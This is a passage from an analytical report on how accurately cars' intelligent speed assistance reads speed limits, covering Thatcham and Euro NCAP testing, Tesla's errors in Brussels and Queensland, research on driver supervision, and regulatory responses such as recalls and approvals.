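| BMW i5 | 98.39% | 90.3% |

All three cars would meet the EU's overall threshold with these figures, yet the MG was wrong at about one in four changes of speed limit. This is possible because a car that misses a change often corrects itself at the next sign. On a hypothetical 100 km drive with 50 changes of limit, a car might get 13 wrong and show the wrong limit for 700 metres each time. It would be right at 37 of 50 changes, or 74%, but wrong for only 13 × 0.7 = 9.1 km, so it would be right for 90.9% of the distance.

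The relation between the two measures also gives a rough idea of how long the errors lasted. If every error begins at a change of limit, then

average length of an error / average distance between changes = share of distance wrong / share of changes wrong.

This is 8.7 / 25.7, or about 34%, for the MG, about 17% for the BMW and about 12% for the Tesla. If limits changed every 2 km, the MG's errors would have lasted nearly 700 metres on average, the BMW's about 330 metres and the Tesla's about 240 metres. The Tesla therefore seems to have corrected its errors sooner than the BMW, though it made more of them. The estimate would be off if a car often switched to a wrong limit where no change was due.

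Neither measure is enough by itself. Distance-based accuracy gives a lot of weight to long motorway stretches, where a car can be right for 50 km after reading one sign, and little to villages and roadworks, where limits change often and drivers most need the information. Event-based accuracy counts an error that lasts 200 metres the same as one that lasts 20 km. For warnings, the number of wrong changes is probably more important, because each can set off a false alarm or suppress a justified one. For a driver who relies on the display to avoid speeding, the distance over which it is wrong also matters.

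Thatcham wants regulators to add an event-based measure to the approval test. Yousif Al-Ani, an engineer there, told Auto Express that the minimum should probably be 90%, which only the BMW would have reached, by a narrow margin. He and Thatcham's chief executive also believe that such errors lead drivers to switch ISA off, but the road test did not measure that.

The cars rank differently by the size of their errors. According to Al-Ani, the Tesla's errors were usually 10 mph too high or too low, while the BMW's were much larger. A car that makes fewer but larger errors may be worse if its cruise control adopts the detected limit. A drop from 60 to 50 mph is a nuisance, but a drop from 70 to 20 mph could surprise the driver behind. The published results do not include the full range of errors or how many were too high, so they do not show which car would have been more dangerous.

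All three cars at times showed limits that do not exist on British public roads: 5, 10, 15 and 100 mph. The cameras may have read some of these correctly, because 5 and 10 mph signs are common in car parks and on private sites. Either way, a simple check against a short list of permitted limits would have rejected them. *Real-world testing reveals weaknesses in intelligent speed assist approval framework* (Awan, 2026) quotes Al-Ani as asking for such a filter in each market.

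### Which sources the three cars used

Thatcham's results cannot be used to compare cameras with maps. The Tesla used map data, according to its manual for European cars, and Al-Ani told Auto Express that the car struggled in the countryside, where that data was not as good. According to BMW's instructions for the i7, that car shows only numerical signs if it has no navigation system, so the i5 may well use its navigation map too. Neither Auto Express nor Autocar states which sources the BMW and the MG used. The MG's low score could be due to a camera without a map, a poor map, or a poor rule for choosing between the camera and the map.

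The Tesla's errors show that a map does not guarantee accuracy. It also had trouble with LED signs, which is more likely to be a camera problem. The lights on these signs switch on and off too quickly for people to notice, but a camera with a short exposure can catch some of them while they are dark and record an incomplete image. The EU's sign catalogue specifies that electronic signs should refresh at least 1,000 times a second so that cameras capture the whole image. It is unknown whether a slower refresh rate caused the trouble in Thatcham's test.

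Three cars are a small sample, though Thatcham says their systems are representative of 10% of those in new cars. The roads were British, and a map or a camera may do better or worse elsewhere. Within these limits, the test is good evidence that a system can meet the EU's overall threshold and still be wrong at a quarter of all changes. Thatcham recommends improving camera recognition, map data and sensor fusion together, without favouring one source over the others.

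### Euro NCAP's road checks

Euro NCAP has moved in the direction that Thatcham recommends. According to Autocar, Euro NCAP's earlier procedure was a 60-mile drive on mixed roads followed by checks on a test track. Under that procedure, the MG ZS and the BMW 5 Series, which includes the i5, were both rated "adequate" for speed assistance. Thatcham's results for these two models differ by 16 percentage points where the speed limit changes, so the earlier rating did not separate a relatively good system from a poor one.

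Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Vehicle Assistance Protocol* (2026) requires a drive of at least 2,000 km on public roads in three to five countries. At least a fifth of the distance must be in each country, and at least a tenth of the total must be at night. The minimum distance is five times that of the EU's approval test. If the speed limit changes every 2 km, the longer drive gives about 1,000 changes to assess instead of 200, which cuts the random uncertainty in an event-based score by more than half.

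The protocol uses both measures, and each can earn a car two of the 40 points available for driver assistance. For distance, the car must be right for more than 80% of the drive. This threshold is lower than the EU's 90%, but the test may not be easier, because Euro NCAP counts every kilometre and every kind of limit, including those that depend on weather or time. For events, the protocol gives the threshold as "> 80 -10%", which probably means 70% after an allowance for error. If so, all three of Thatcham's cars, even the MG, would have earned the points if they had performed as they did in Britain.

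An event in this protocol can be a change in the legal limit or in what the car displays, so a car loses marks if it switches from a correct 100 to a false 60 while the limit is still 100. When the legal limit changes, the display must change no more than two seconds before or after. Events include only the kinds of limit that the manufacturer claims its system can handle. If the manufacturer does not claim school-hour limits, the car loses no event-based marks for missing them, but the error still reduces its distance-based score.

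The choice of roads may also inflate the results. In each country, at least 60% of the distance must be on highways and only 5% to 10% on urban roads. Highways have long stretches between speed-limit changes, which raises distance-based accuracy. A car could show the wrong limit for most of the urban distance and lose less than ten percentage points of overall accuracy.

Like the EU, Euro NCAP accepts speed-limit data from any source, whether camera, map or both, but its scoring slightly favours cars with map data. A car that continuously receives speed-limit data while driving earns two points, and one that gets updates over the air at least every quarter earns one. A camera-only car would presumably earn none of these points, but it could still earn those for accuracy and for conditional, implicit and electronic limits if it reads them well enough.

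Under Euro NCAP's protocol, a car can earn eight points for cruise control that adopts the detected speed limit, but only four for detecting the limit accurately. The protocol's rules for speed control set no minimum accuracy, so a car can earn the eight points even if its readings miss the accuracy targets. A stricter scheme would award them only to cars that met both accuracy thresholds.

Results from these longer drives will be more useful than the earlier ratings if Euro NCAP publishes the percentages and states which sources each car used. A short verdict reveals little, as its October 2024 assessment of assisted motorway driving shows. Euro NCAP (2024) found that the speed assistance in the BYD Atto 3 "did not interpret road signs correctly", and gave the car's assisted driving its lowest grade, "Not Recommended". The announcement does not specify which signs the car got wrong or how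 often. The car received this grade mainly because its cruise control reacted poorly to stationary vehicles and because, if the driver stopped responding, it switched off steering support but kept controlling its speed. The BMW i5 received "Very Good", the top grade of the five cars.

The draft *Intelligent Speed Assistance Test and Rating Protocol* (2026), from the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), uses a closed track so that testers do not have to break the speed limit on public roads. It covers whether the system is on when the car starts, how it displays the limit, and how it warns a driver who exceeds it. A closed track suits tests of warnings, which need repeated speeding under controlled conditions, but it cannot show how often a car has the wrong limit in ordinary traffic or how good its map is.

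### Tesla's system in Belgian 30 km/h zones

An average over thousands of kilometres can hide a failure that affects one kind of road. A test in Belgium appears to have found such a case. Johanna.be, a non-profit that campaigns for the safety of pedestrians and cyclists, drove a Tesla on low-speed streets using Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which is partial automation despite its name. The tests ran from the evening of 20 July to the morning of 22 July 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *Tesla's self-driving mode showed many issue during tests in Brussels*. They covered about 400 km, according to a Reuters report in Claims Journal, *Tesla's Supervised Self-Driving System Often Misreads Speed Limits, Belgian Safety Group Finds* (2026).

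The group published its report on 24 September together with a summary, Johanna.be's *Full Self Driving dans les zones à basse vitesse* (2026) ("Full Self Driving in low-speed zones"). The Tesla exceeded the limit on 55% of the 30 km/h stretches the group tested in the Brussels region. On those stretches it averaged 44 km/h. In 20 km/h residential zones, it drove too fast in 42% of cases.

The car's display matters more here than its speed. Autoblog.nl's *Tesla FSD rijdt continu te hard in België* ("Tesla FSD constantly drives too fast in Belgium") reports that the display showed the wrong limit on about 90% of the Brussels stretches. In many cases the car detected and displayed the 30 sign, then changed the limit to 50 a few seconds later without passing another sign. The group had switched off the speed offset, which lets the car travel a chosen percentage above the limit.

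This looks like a failure after recognition. The camera seems to have read the sign correctly, and some later step replaced the value. At least three explanations fit what the group saw:

- The map may have held an old limit of 50 and overruled the camera.
- The software may have dropped the 30 too soon. A zone sign in Belgium applies until the sign that ends the zone, so a car that treats it like an ordinary sign could discard it after a short distance or at the first junction.
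- The car may have fallen back on the usual limit for a Belgian town. The EU's sign catalogue gives 50 km/h as the expected value for a Belgian town-entry sign, and lets a car use 30 instead if it can tell which region it is in.

Nothing published establishes which of these happened, or whether it was something else. Tesla could settle it by providing a log of the camera's reading, the map's value and the final choice, but the company did not respond to Reuters. If the map overruled a correct reading, the second source made the result worse, and the outcome conflicted with the EU's principle that an actual numerical sign should take precedence. If the software dropped the limit too soon, an up-to-date map would have corrected the error.

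The group also drove a Citroën C3 along the same routes. Autoblog.nl reports that its conventional sign recognition identified every sign and always showed 30. Unclear or missing signs are therefore an unlikely explanation for the Tesla's errors. The result also shows that a simple system can do better than a far more complex one on a particular kind of street. However, the group compared only two cars, on routes chosen for their low limits. The C3 might do worse on slip roads or roads with implicit limits.

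The Tesla's speed depends on more than the displayed limit, so the wrong display does not fully explain the speeding. If the display was wrong on 90% of the stretches and the car was too fast on 55%, then on at least 35% it showed the wrong limit but did not drive too fast. Slow traffic was probably not the only reason it stayed within the limit, because on stretches with no car ahead and no red light it exceeded the limit 59% of the time, only slightly more than the 55% overall. Tesla's *Article 39* page also describes an exemption that lets the system exceed the detected limit to match surrounding traffic.

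Johanna.be's results should be treated with some caution because it is an advocacy group. It wants slower traffic in the streets it tested, it chose the routes, and it has asked the authorities to reconsider the system's approval. However, it published videos of some of the incidents, and it reported that the car drove cautiously and courteously around pedestrians and cyclists, which does not help its case. Anyone with the same car and software can also easily check its main finding by driving into a 30 zone in Brussels and watching the screen. A repeat by a testing organisation with no position on the matter would be valuable.

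The result was similar on cycle streets, where Belgian law sets a limit of 30 km/h and forbids cars to overtake cyclists. Landymore (2026), in *Study Finds that FSD Drives like a Homicidal Maniac Around Cyclists*, quotes the group's finding that the Tesla did not show the correct limit on any of the six cycle streets the group tested. The article also wrongly says that the car drove through the 30 km/h zones at 50 km/h. That was the limit on the display, and the car averaged 44 km/h on the stretches where it was speeding.

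An approval test could easily miss such a failure. Suppose a 400 km route includes 100 km of urban roads, 20 km of them in 30 zones, and a car shows the wrong limit on 90% of those 20 km. If it makes no other errors, it is right for 82% of the urban distance and 95.5% of the whole route, so it passes. A car can therefore meet a threshold for urban roads as a group while failing on the streets with the lowest limits, where children and cyclists are most likely to be on the road. A separate minimum accuracy for each common speed limit would catch this.

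### School zones in Australia

Researchers at the University of Queensland (2026) used the same Tesla system on Australian roads for 100 days and had to intervene more than 90% of the time at limits that apply only at certain times, such as those in school zones. As in Brussels, the car has to read the number and also work out whether the limit is in force.

In one of the Queensland cases, the Tesla correctly slowed to a school-zone limit, but it was evening and school had long finished. European approval would not necessarily reveal this weakness, because the EU's road test leaves out signs that are ambiguous about the time of day and accepts the most common condition where a limit varies. A map that stores the hours when a limit applies could help, as could software that reads the smaller text on the sign.

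## What studies show about the driver as a safeguard

The Queensland researchers could correct the Tesla because they were watching for mistakes. Every driver using partial automation has that duty, and manufacturers rely on it. Kia's *Limitations of Intelligent Speed Limit Assist* warns that the function may show the wrong limit or control speed incorrectly, and makes the driver responsible for following the limit. One owner told the British consumer organisation Which? that her Hyundai i20 had shown 80 mph in a 30 mph zone. Hyundai replied that the driver remains ultimately responsible and must stay aware of speed limits.

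UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), the international approval rule for partial automation, likewise accepts that a system may not follow every country's traffic rules and treats the driver's continued involvement as compensation for this.

There is a good argument for using the driver as a safeguard, because the driver passes the same signs as the camera, including temporary ones that no map contains, and human eyesight fails in different ways from a neural network. The driver can also override the car at any time with a pedal. A misread sign need not be dangerous if the driver notices the sign, realises that the car has a different limit, and acts before the speed has changed much.

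### Noticing the sign

Drivers often fail to notice signs on roads they know. Harms and Brookhuis (2016), in *Dynamic traffic management on a familiar road*, had 24 people drive the same simulated route 19 times on five days. The route included a motorway with electronic speed limits above every lane. On the last drive, four of eight consecutive signs changed from 80 to 100 km/h, and 14 of the 24 drivers (58.3%) failed to notice the change and saw the 80 they expected.

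The researchers had expected only 6.25% of drivers to miss the change by chance, assuming an even chance of missing each of the four signs (0.5⁴). The exact share who missed it is uncertain because the study's measures of noticing gave different results. Practice also changed what drivers noticed in a longer simulator study at the University of Waikato, in which Starkey and colleagues had 29 people drive the same road over 20 sessions in three months.

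Harms's later doctoral research is a partial counterpoint. *In traffic we see more than we think* (University of Groningen, 2021) reports that drivers take in more than they consciously notice and can avoid an obstacle without being aware of it. That helps with steering, but to dispute the number on a display, a driver probably has to know what number was on the sign.

On a familiar road, the driver's memory works much like a stored map. A driver who knows that the limit on a street has always been 35 can tell that a displayed 85 is wrong. But memory also goes out of date like a map. If the camera misses a temporary 30 sign and the display still shows the usual 50, the wrong limit matches what the driver remembers.

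### Noticing that the car is wrong

A misread sign is what researchers call a silent failure, because the car carries on normally and gives no warning. *From Awareness to Intent* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) summarises two earlier experiments which suggest that drivers deal with such failures badly. In one, when lane keeping failed silently, drivers who were busy with another task responded more slowly and strayed further from the lane. In the other, drivers braked later after a silent failure than when driving manually.

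Wang, He and colleagues had 48 drivers in a simulator each face six silent failures, in situations such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked vehicle. Some drivers had a windscreen display that marked the objects the system had detected, some saw the car's planned path, some saw both and some saw neither. Marking the detected objects improved drivers' awareness of the situation the most, and the analysis suggests that better awareness led to better takeovers.

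A speed-limit display is a simple version of the same aid, since it shows the driver what the car has read. But it can be harder to check, because the sign may already be out of view when the display changes, while a pedestrian the car hasn't marked is still in front of the driver.

Drivers may also misjudge how well they are supervising. Downes (2025), in *Research shows vehicle automation can leave drivers at risk*, reports a Macquarie University study in which people using automation recognised hazards more slowly than active drivers and overestimated both their awareness and their readiness to respond.

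*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) reports a simulator study at Delft in which 24 drivers supervised a car that steered itself toward a motorcycle in every automated trial. The researchers had told the drivers that the system might fail and that they needed to intervene. Each trial lasted under two minutes, so staying alert was much easier than it would be over months of uneventful commuting.

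The Delft study is more informative about overriding. Participants felt less in control when the steering wheel resisted them, though George and colleagues call their results preliminary. In *Kia, Porsche, Renault, and Toyota raise the standard for Assisted Driving systems* (2025), Euro NCAP criticises the Tesla Model S, a production car, because its steering resists the driver and then switches the assistance off. Correcting a wrong speed is simpler because the driver only has to press a pedal, so acting is probably the easiest part of the task once the driver has realised that the limit is wrong.

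All the failures in the two 2026 simulator studies could have led to a collision. A wrong speed limit puts nothing in the driver's path, so drivers probably detect it less often than those experiments suggest.

### How much time the driver has

If cruise control adopts a limit that is too high and the car accelerates at 1.5 m/s², it gains 4.5 m/s, or about 16 km/h, in three seconds. The table uses that rate to compare a believable error, where the car reads 50 in a 30 km/h zone, with an absurd one, where it reads 85 on a 35 mph road, as in McAfee's test.

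| Time since the car began to accelerate | 30 km/h read as 50 | 35 mph (56 km/h) read as 85 mph (137 km/h) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 30 km/h | 56 km/h |
| 2 seconds | 41 km/h | 67 km/h |
| 3 seconds | 46 km/h | 73 km/h |
| 5 seconds | 50 km/h | 83 km/h |
| 10 seconds | 50 km/h | 110 km/h |
| 15 seconds | 50 km/h | 137 km/h |

When the system misreads a sign as an absurdly high speed limit, the car takes 15 seconds to reach that speed, and the error becomes more obvious during that time. The car keeps accelerating and closes on other traffic, and the display shows a speed that makes no sense on that road. An attentive driver has a good chance of stopping the acceleration early, as McAfee's researchers did.

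In the case of the believable error, the car finishes accelerating from 30 to 50 km/h after 3.7 seconds and about 41 metres. It then holds a normal town speed that matches its display, so a driver who missed the sign has little reason to object, particularly in a city where most streets have a limit of 50. At that speed the car has 2.8 times the kinetic energy it had at 30. With a one-second reaction and braking at 7 m/s², it needs about 28 metres to stop instead of 13.

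A driver distracted for two seconds can miss most of this change, because the car in the example gains 11 of the 20 km/h in that time. The European Transport Safety Council's *New Driver Monitoring Requirements for Assisted Driving* cites a 2006 study of everyday driving in which glances of more than two seconds away from the road at least doubled the risk of a crash or near-crash.

Checking the display at the sign may not be enough either. In the Brussels tests, the Tesla often showed the correct limit of 30 and changed it to 50 a few seconds later, so a driver who checked only at the sign would have missed the error.

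Regulation 171 requires the car to display the detected limit continuously and to give a sound or vibration when that limit changes, although the driver may turn this signal off permanently. The car also signals when it exceeds the detected limit, but this is little help if that limit is too high. The regulation allows but does not require manufacturers to let the driver confirm or reject each change.

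The regulation also bars assistance above the highest speed limit in the country. Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *BMW Fiasco* discusses a press report of a BMW that tried to reach 110 mph on a British country road after misreading signs. Under this rule, the system would have stopped assisting at 70 mph. The rule works like a coarse plausibility check, but it would not catch a system that reads a limit of 50 in a 30 zone.

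### Limits that are too low

Regulation 171 requires the car to adopt a newly detected limit automatically if it is below the car's current maximum speed. If the new limit is higher, the regulation mostly leaves the car's response to the manufacturer, who has to document it. Adopting lower limits automatically is sensible protection against speeding, but it also allows a reading that is too low to take effect without the driver's consent.

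If a car travelling at 120 km/h wrongly adopts a limit of 50 km/h and brakes at 3 m/s², it loses 32 km/h in three seconds. A car that was following one second (33 metres) behind, whose driver has not yet reacted, is then 13.5 metres closer. At 1 m/s², the braking car would lose only 11 km/h in the same time and the gap would shrink by 4.5 metres. The regulation requires deceleration to stay manageable for the driver and surrounding traffic, and gentle braking is the simplest way to achieve that.

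The driver feels the car brake but may not know why, and could reasonably suspect an obstacle. A careful driver may therefore hesitate to press the accelerator, which is the correct response to a false speed limit but the wrong one to a real hazard.

### How assistance changes the speed drivers choose

Drivers may not be a reliable safeguard against speeding, because many don't keep to the limit themselves and so may not object when the car exceeds it. In *Speeding Behavior While Using Adaptive Cruise Control and Lane Centering*, researchers observed 40 drivers in real driving for about four weeks. The probability of speeding was 77% in manual driving, 95% with adaptive cruise control and 96% when the car also steered. When they sped, drivers were 6.1 mph over the limit in manual driving and about 7 mph with assistance. IIHS's *Adaptive cruise control spurs drivers to speed* (2021) explains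 that many drivers pick a set speed above the limit and leave it there.

Gershon, Noonan and Lenneman (2025), in *The Impact of Electrification and Partial Automation on Driver Speeding Behavior*, found a similar pattern in more recent data. They recorded 24 drivers for a month each, half in a Tesla Model 3 with Autopilot and half in a Cadillac CT6 with Super Cruise, over about 38,000 miles. On motorways and similar roads, periods of speeding lasted 2.9 times as long with partial automation as in manual driving, and the excess speed was 1.3 times as great.

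Neither study shows that assistance causes speeding. Drivers may switch it on when the road is clear, which is also when speeding is easiest, and a car holding a set speed above the limit will stay above it for longer than one whose driver is working the pedal. Gershon and colleagues also used position data to look up the speed limit, so errors in the stored limits could affect their figures.

When a car misreads a sign, the driver's habit of speeding matters more than the reason for it. Someone who normally drives 7 mph over the limit is unlikely to be alarmed when the car settles at 10 mph over it. The Tesla's errors in Thatcham's test were usually about that size.

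### Trust and switching off

Drivers can respond to false warnings by switching the system off. The best evidence on use comes from Cox, Reagan and Cicchino (2024), in *Drivers' use of front crash prevention, lane departure warning and prevention*. Observers read the speed-warning settings of 1,214 vehicles being serviced at ten dealerships around Washington, DC, so the data don't depend on drivers' memories. Visual warnings were on in 70% of the vehicles, but only 14% of vehicles with an audible alert had it turned on.

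Some owners may never have tried the optional sound, so the 14% does not show how many drivers switched it off. It is still far below the share in a survey cited by Cox and colleagues, in which over 60% of drivers were open to keeping such an alert on. They also cite an estimate that widespread use of audible warnings would cut fatal crashes by about 5%, a benefit that a silent system gives up. The figures do not apply to Europe, because these American cars keep the last setting, whereas European cars must switch ISA on again at every start.

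European figures come mostly from surveys, and they differ widely. In January 2025, Which? surveyed 1,561 British car owners, and 46% of those with speed assistance said they switched it off at least some of the time. *Vehicle safety technology*, a report by the British road-safety charity Brake, found that 10.9% of 2,016 drivers surveyed in March 2025 had switched off intelligent speed assistance (ISA). Much of the gap arises because Brake's figure includes drivers whose cars lack ISA. Only about 35% of its respondents said their car had the system, so roughly a third of those with it had switched it off.

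Brake's survey also shows that such answers can be unreliable. In it, 8% of drivers claimed to have switched off a feature that drivers cannot switch off, the emergency stop signal, which flashes the brake lights when a driver brakes hard.

Professional drivers seem to tolerate ISA better. ETSC's *HGV safety systems frequently deactivated by drivers, according to German survey* (2026) reports that 59% of more than 500 truck drivers did not use their assistance systems continuously. According to Trans.info, the figure was 56% for lane keeping and 16% for ISA.

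It is much less clear whether misread signs are why drivers switch off speed assistance. Most people who told Which? that they had disabled it felt they did not need it. Of those who had switched off ISA in Brake's survey, 44% found it annoying and 31% did not think it made them safer. Their annoyance does not show that the warnings were wrong, since a correct warning can be just as annoying to a driver who means to speed. An Australian survey by Monash University offers more direct evidence. Collision Repair Mag's *Safety Switch* reports that 20% of more than 500 drivers had disabled assistance features, and that 41% of those did not trust the technology to work correctly. But those answers also covered lane keeping and automatic braking.

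*Drivers are turning off safety systems because they don’t trust them* (Doyle, 2026) quotes Thatcham's chief executive, Jonathan Hewett, as directly blaming wrong speed limits, but this is expert opinion.

Some drivers trust partial automation too much. IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (2022) reports a survey of regular users in which 53% of Super Cruise users, 42% of Autopilot users and 12% of Nissan ProPILOT users were comfortable treating their cars as fully self-driving. The introduction to Regulation 171 states that the better the system, the more likely drivers are to trust it and supervise it less.

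A better camera can therefore weaken the driver's check on it. Suppose, for illustration, that a camera misreads 5% of signs and a wary driver catches 80% of the errors, leaving 1% of signs misread and uncorrected. If a new camera misreads only 1%, but the driver has grown used to correct readings and catches only 20% of the errors, 0.8% remain. The camera is five times as accurate, but the driver and camera together are only slightly more accurate than before. A check against map data would not weaken in this way.

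Michael Passingham, a car expert at Which?, sees a benefit in visible errors. He has driven cars that wrongly indicated he was 50 mph over the limit, and he finds that even faulty systems make him drive more consciously. But he tests cars for a living, and an owner might turn the system off instead.

### What driver monitoring checks

Regulation 171 requires a car with partial automation to monitor whether the driver has hands on the wheel, eyes on the road or both. If the driver seems disengaged, the system gives warnings, and if the driver still does not respond, it stops the car.

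A camera-based monitor typically films the driver's face and uses head and eye position to estimate where the driver is looking. It can detect someone reading a phone, but it cannot tell whether a driver facing the road has noticed the last sign, remembered its number and compared it with the display. The regulation's introduction states that such systems detect physical signs of disengagement and cannot directly assess cognitive disengagement.

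Drivers have to look away from the road to check whether the system has misread a sign. Euro NCAP criticised the Tesla Model S and Volvo EX30 for placing alerts on a central touchscreen, which draws the driver's eyes away. It praised the Porsche Macan for showing the system's status in a head-up display, in the driver's line of sight. Showing the speed limit there too would let drivers compare it with the sign more quickly.

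A monitor could in principle record whether the driver glanced at the display after the limit changed. If the driver did not look, that would be a reason to ask for confirmation before accelerating. But a glance would not prove that the driver had compared the two numbers.

In 2026, the UN working party responsible for automated vehicles adopted a draft revision of the rules with stronger monitoring provisions and sent it for a vote in June, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Norway's representative welcomed those provisions but objected that the draft also allowed more hands-off driving and more manoeuvres that the car starts by itself. Both would leave the driver with less to do, which makes supervision harder to sustain.

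### Evidence that supervision works

Defenders of supervised assistance can reply that simulators exaggerate the problem and that millions of drivers deal with wrong limits every day without harm. Some data point in this direction. Telematics Wire's *IIHS study finds drivers significantly more likely to speed* reports that an analysis of insurance claims and other research suggest adaptive cruise control may lower crash risk. If drivers regularly failed to control these systems, one would expect higher crash risk.

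But the claims concern adaptive cruise control as a whole. Its main benefit is probably keeping a safe distance from the vehicle ahead, which could outweigh a good deal of harm from wrong speeds. Also, in many of these cars the driver set the speed, so a misread sign could not have changed it.

The road tests give more direct evidence that people can correct a wrong limit. McAfee's researchers braked in time, and the team in Queensland repeatedly intervened at time-dependent limits. But they all knew what to look for, so their results show that alert drivers can step in, not how tired commuters usually respond.

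Successful corrections by ordinary drivers mostly go unrecorded. Regulation 171 requires manufacturers to monitor their systems in service, but it defines a safety-critical occurrence as a collision that injures someone or sets off a protective device such as an airbag. This definition excludes drivers who brake after the camera wrongly reads a limit of 50, as well as those who drive through a 30 zone at 50 without hitting anyone. Manufacturers could capture such cases by logging every change of limit with the camera's reading, the map's value and any pedal input in the next ten seconds. Comparing a sample of these logs with the real signs would show how many errors drivers corrected, and how quickly.

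## How manufacturers and regulators have responded to misread signs

Most speed-limit errors leave no public record, but carmakers, suppliers or regulators have responded to a few. They can improve how the system reads signs, add a check on the reading, or limit what the car does with a wrong value, which makes errors less harmful but not less frequent.

### The taped sign, 2019–2020

McAfee told Tesla on 27 September 2019, and Mobileye on 3 October, that a strip of tape on a 35 mph sign could make the cars read it as 85. McAfee published the result more than four months later. Both companies thanked the researchers, but neither planned to change the cars already on the road.

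According to MIT Technology Review, Tesla said it would not fix the problem in that generation of hardware. Steve Povolny, head of the McAfee team, added that owners could not upgrade to the newer hardware. The camera's chip may well have been hard to change, but Tesla could probably have reduced the danger through software. It had used a software release to add the double tap that set the cruise speed to the detected limit, and it could have used another to block a jump of 50 mph or ask the driver to confirm it.

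Beene (2020), in *The score was Tesla 0, electrical tape 1*, reports that Mobileye defended its camera by arguing that the same change can fool human drivers and that it had designed the system to assist a driver, not for autonomous driving. Neither company published a test of the claim about human drivers. McAfee's remark that many people did not notice the tape is evidence against that claim, because someone who saw an ordinary sign presumably read it as 35.

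The argument that the system only assists the driver is stronger, though it relies on the driver alone to catch the camera's mistakes. McAfee did not consider the tape a serious risk to motorists, and Povolny thought attackers were unlikely to use the method before cars drove themselves.

In 2020, Mobileye also said that autonomous vehicles "will not rely on sensing alone" and would be supported by crowd-sourced maps and other sources. Three years later it announced a camera-only system for intelligent speed assistance (ISA). The 2020 statement concerned cars without a responsible driver, so the later system does not plainly reverse it. Still, the statement implies that a camera needs some independent check. In driver assistance, the driver has to provide that check if the car has no map.

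The only technical improvement was in newer cameras. Mobileye told McAfee that its more recent versions dealt with the problem, and McAfee's brief test of a 2020 car supported this. Only people who bought a new car benefited. The test doesn't show that the newer camera would resist other alterations, such as the paper on the digits in the Zagreb test.

Missy Cummings, a robotics professor then at Duke University, told Beene that autonomous cars should have to pass a "vision test". The EU now has a similar test for driver assistance as part of its approval of intelligent speed assistance (ISA), but it uses undamaged signs.

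### Where Tesla's speed limits have come from

Tesla introduced Speed Assist in 2014, when its cars read signs with Mobileye's camera, but it stopped using Mobileye's systems in 2016. When McAfee published its findings in 2020, the newest Teslas did not appear to read signs, so they presumably took the limit from a map. This is consistent with the warning in a 2018 Model 3 manual that the system can look up the limit of a nearby road.

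Tape on a sign could not affect such a car, but the car also could not detect a new limit at roadworks. Tesla had made this change about three years before McAfee's disclosure, so it was not a response to the tape.

Tesla's cars were reading signs again by February 2023, when the company mentioned detected speed-limit signs in a recall report. Its current European cars use both signs and map data, but this did not prevent the errors in Brussels.

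### The 2023 recall in the United States

On 25 January 2023 the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), asked Tesla to recall Full Self-Driving Beta, an earlier American version of the partial automation that Johanna.be later tested in Brussels. The recall covered 362,758 cars.

Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-085* (2023) describes four situations in which the car might break traffic laws "before some drivers may intervene". Three concern yellow lights, stop signs and turn-only lanes. The fourth concerns how the car adjusts its speed in "certain variable speed zones", based on detected speed-limit signs, the driver's speed offset, or both.

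This wording does not establish that the software misread any signs. A car could read a sign correctly and slow down too late, or follow an offset the driver had chosen. According to Green Car Reports, NHTSA said the system may not respond sufficiently to changes in posted limits or to the driver's adjustment of speed. That suggests a slow or incomplete response more than a misread limit, though it doesn't rule out misreading.

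Tesla's description of the remedy is just as vague. The company promised an over-the-air software update that would "improve how FSD Beta negotiates certain driving maneuvers", but did not say what the update would change. It also left the cause of the defect blank in its report. Tesla's letter to owners, *IMPORTANT SAFETY RECALL*, tells them to check for software version 2022.45.10 or later and does not mention speed limits. These documents don't show whether the update improved the sign reading, made the car slow down sooner or restricted the offset.

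Tesla emphasises in its report that the driver must supervise constantly and intervene when necessary. NHTSA nevertheless treated the car's behaviour as a safety defect, concluding that the system created "an unreasonable risk to motor vehicle safety" because it did not follow traffic laws well enough. Tesla disagreed with the analysis but carried out the recall. Hyundai, by contrast, answered the complaint about its i20 by pointing to the driver's responsibility.

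Tesla had found 18 warranty claims that might relate to any of the four situations, about one for every 20,000 cars, and knew of no injuries or deaths. But warranty claims are a poor measure of this kind of error, because a driver who brakes when the car misses a lower speed limit has nothing to repair and little reason to make a claim.

### Dutch approval and the reasons for the speed offset

On 10 April 2026, the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) after more than 18 months of testing. The approval is provisional and applies only in the Netherlands. RDW used an EU procedure for technology that does not fit existing rules. The manufacturer must show that its design is at least as safe as those rules require. Other member states can each accept the approval while the EU decides.

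Traficom (2026), the Finnish transport agency, examined the system in June and described two features that affect what happens after a wrong reading. The first is the speed offset, which at the time let the driver allow up to 50% above the detected limit. The car adapts its speed to the situation rather than holding that higher speed constantly, as ordinary cruise control would. The second lets the car match the speed of other traffic when the detected limit is uncertain or inaccurate, which Traficom lists as a departure from current legislation.

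Tesla justified the offset partly by pointing to misread signs. If the car reads the limit as too low, it may travel too slowly for the road, and the offset gives the driver room to correct this. Tesla also argued that a car keeping strictly to the limit could disrupt traffic where other drivers do not. Traficom pointed out that the setting also enables intentional speeding, which is already very common in Finland.

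The offset is a poor remedy for misread signs. It raises the permitted speed by the same percentage whether the reading is too low, correct or too high, so it makes a high reading more dangerous. A driver can instead correct a single low reading by pressing the accelerator, without raising the permitted speed when signs are read correctly.

Matching the traffic is better in some cases. If a car on a motorway has wrongly adopted a limit of 50 km/h, vehicles passing at 120 km/h are strong evidence of a mistake. The evidence is much weaker in towns, where a street with cars travelling at 45 km/h could have a limit of 50, or a limit of 30 that most drivers ignore. An empty street has no traffic to match. The software must also detect that its limit is doubtful, which it may not do after misreading a sign with high confidence.

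If many cars used this rule, they would increasingly match one another's speed. A shared error could then look like evidence from independent drivers.

### From 50% to 10%

The offset became a main point of dispute between governments. Tesla Mag (2026), a French publication for Tesla owners, reports that two member states raised concerns about it at an EU meeting on 5 May. TechCentral.ie reports that Sweden's Transport Administration, in a letter obtained by Reuters, opposed approval unless Tesla removed the ability to exceed speed limits. France had similar concerns about speeding, and about whether drivers would pay attention.

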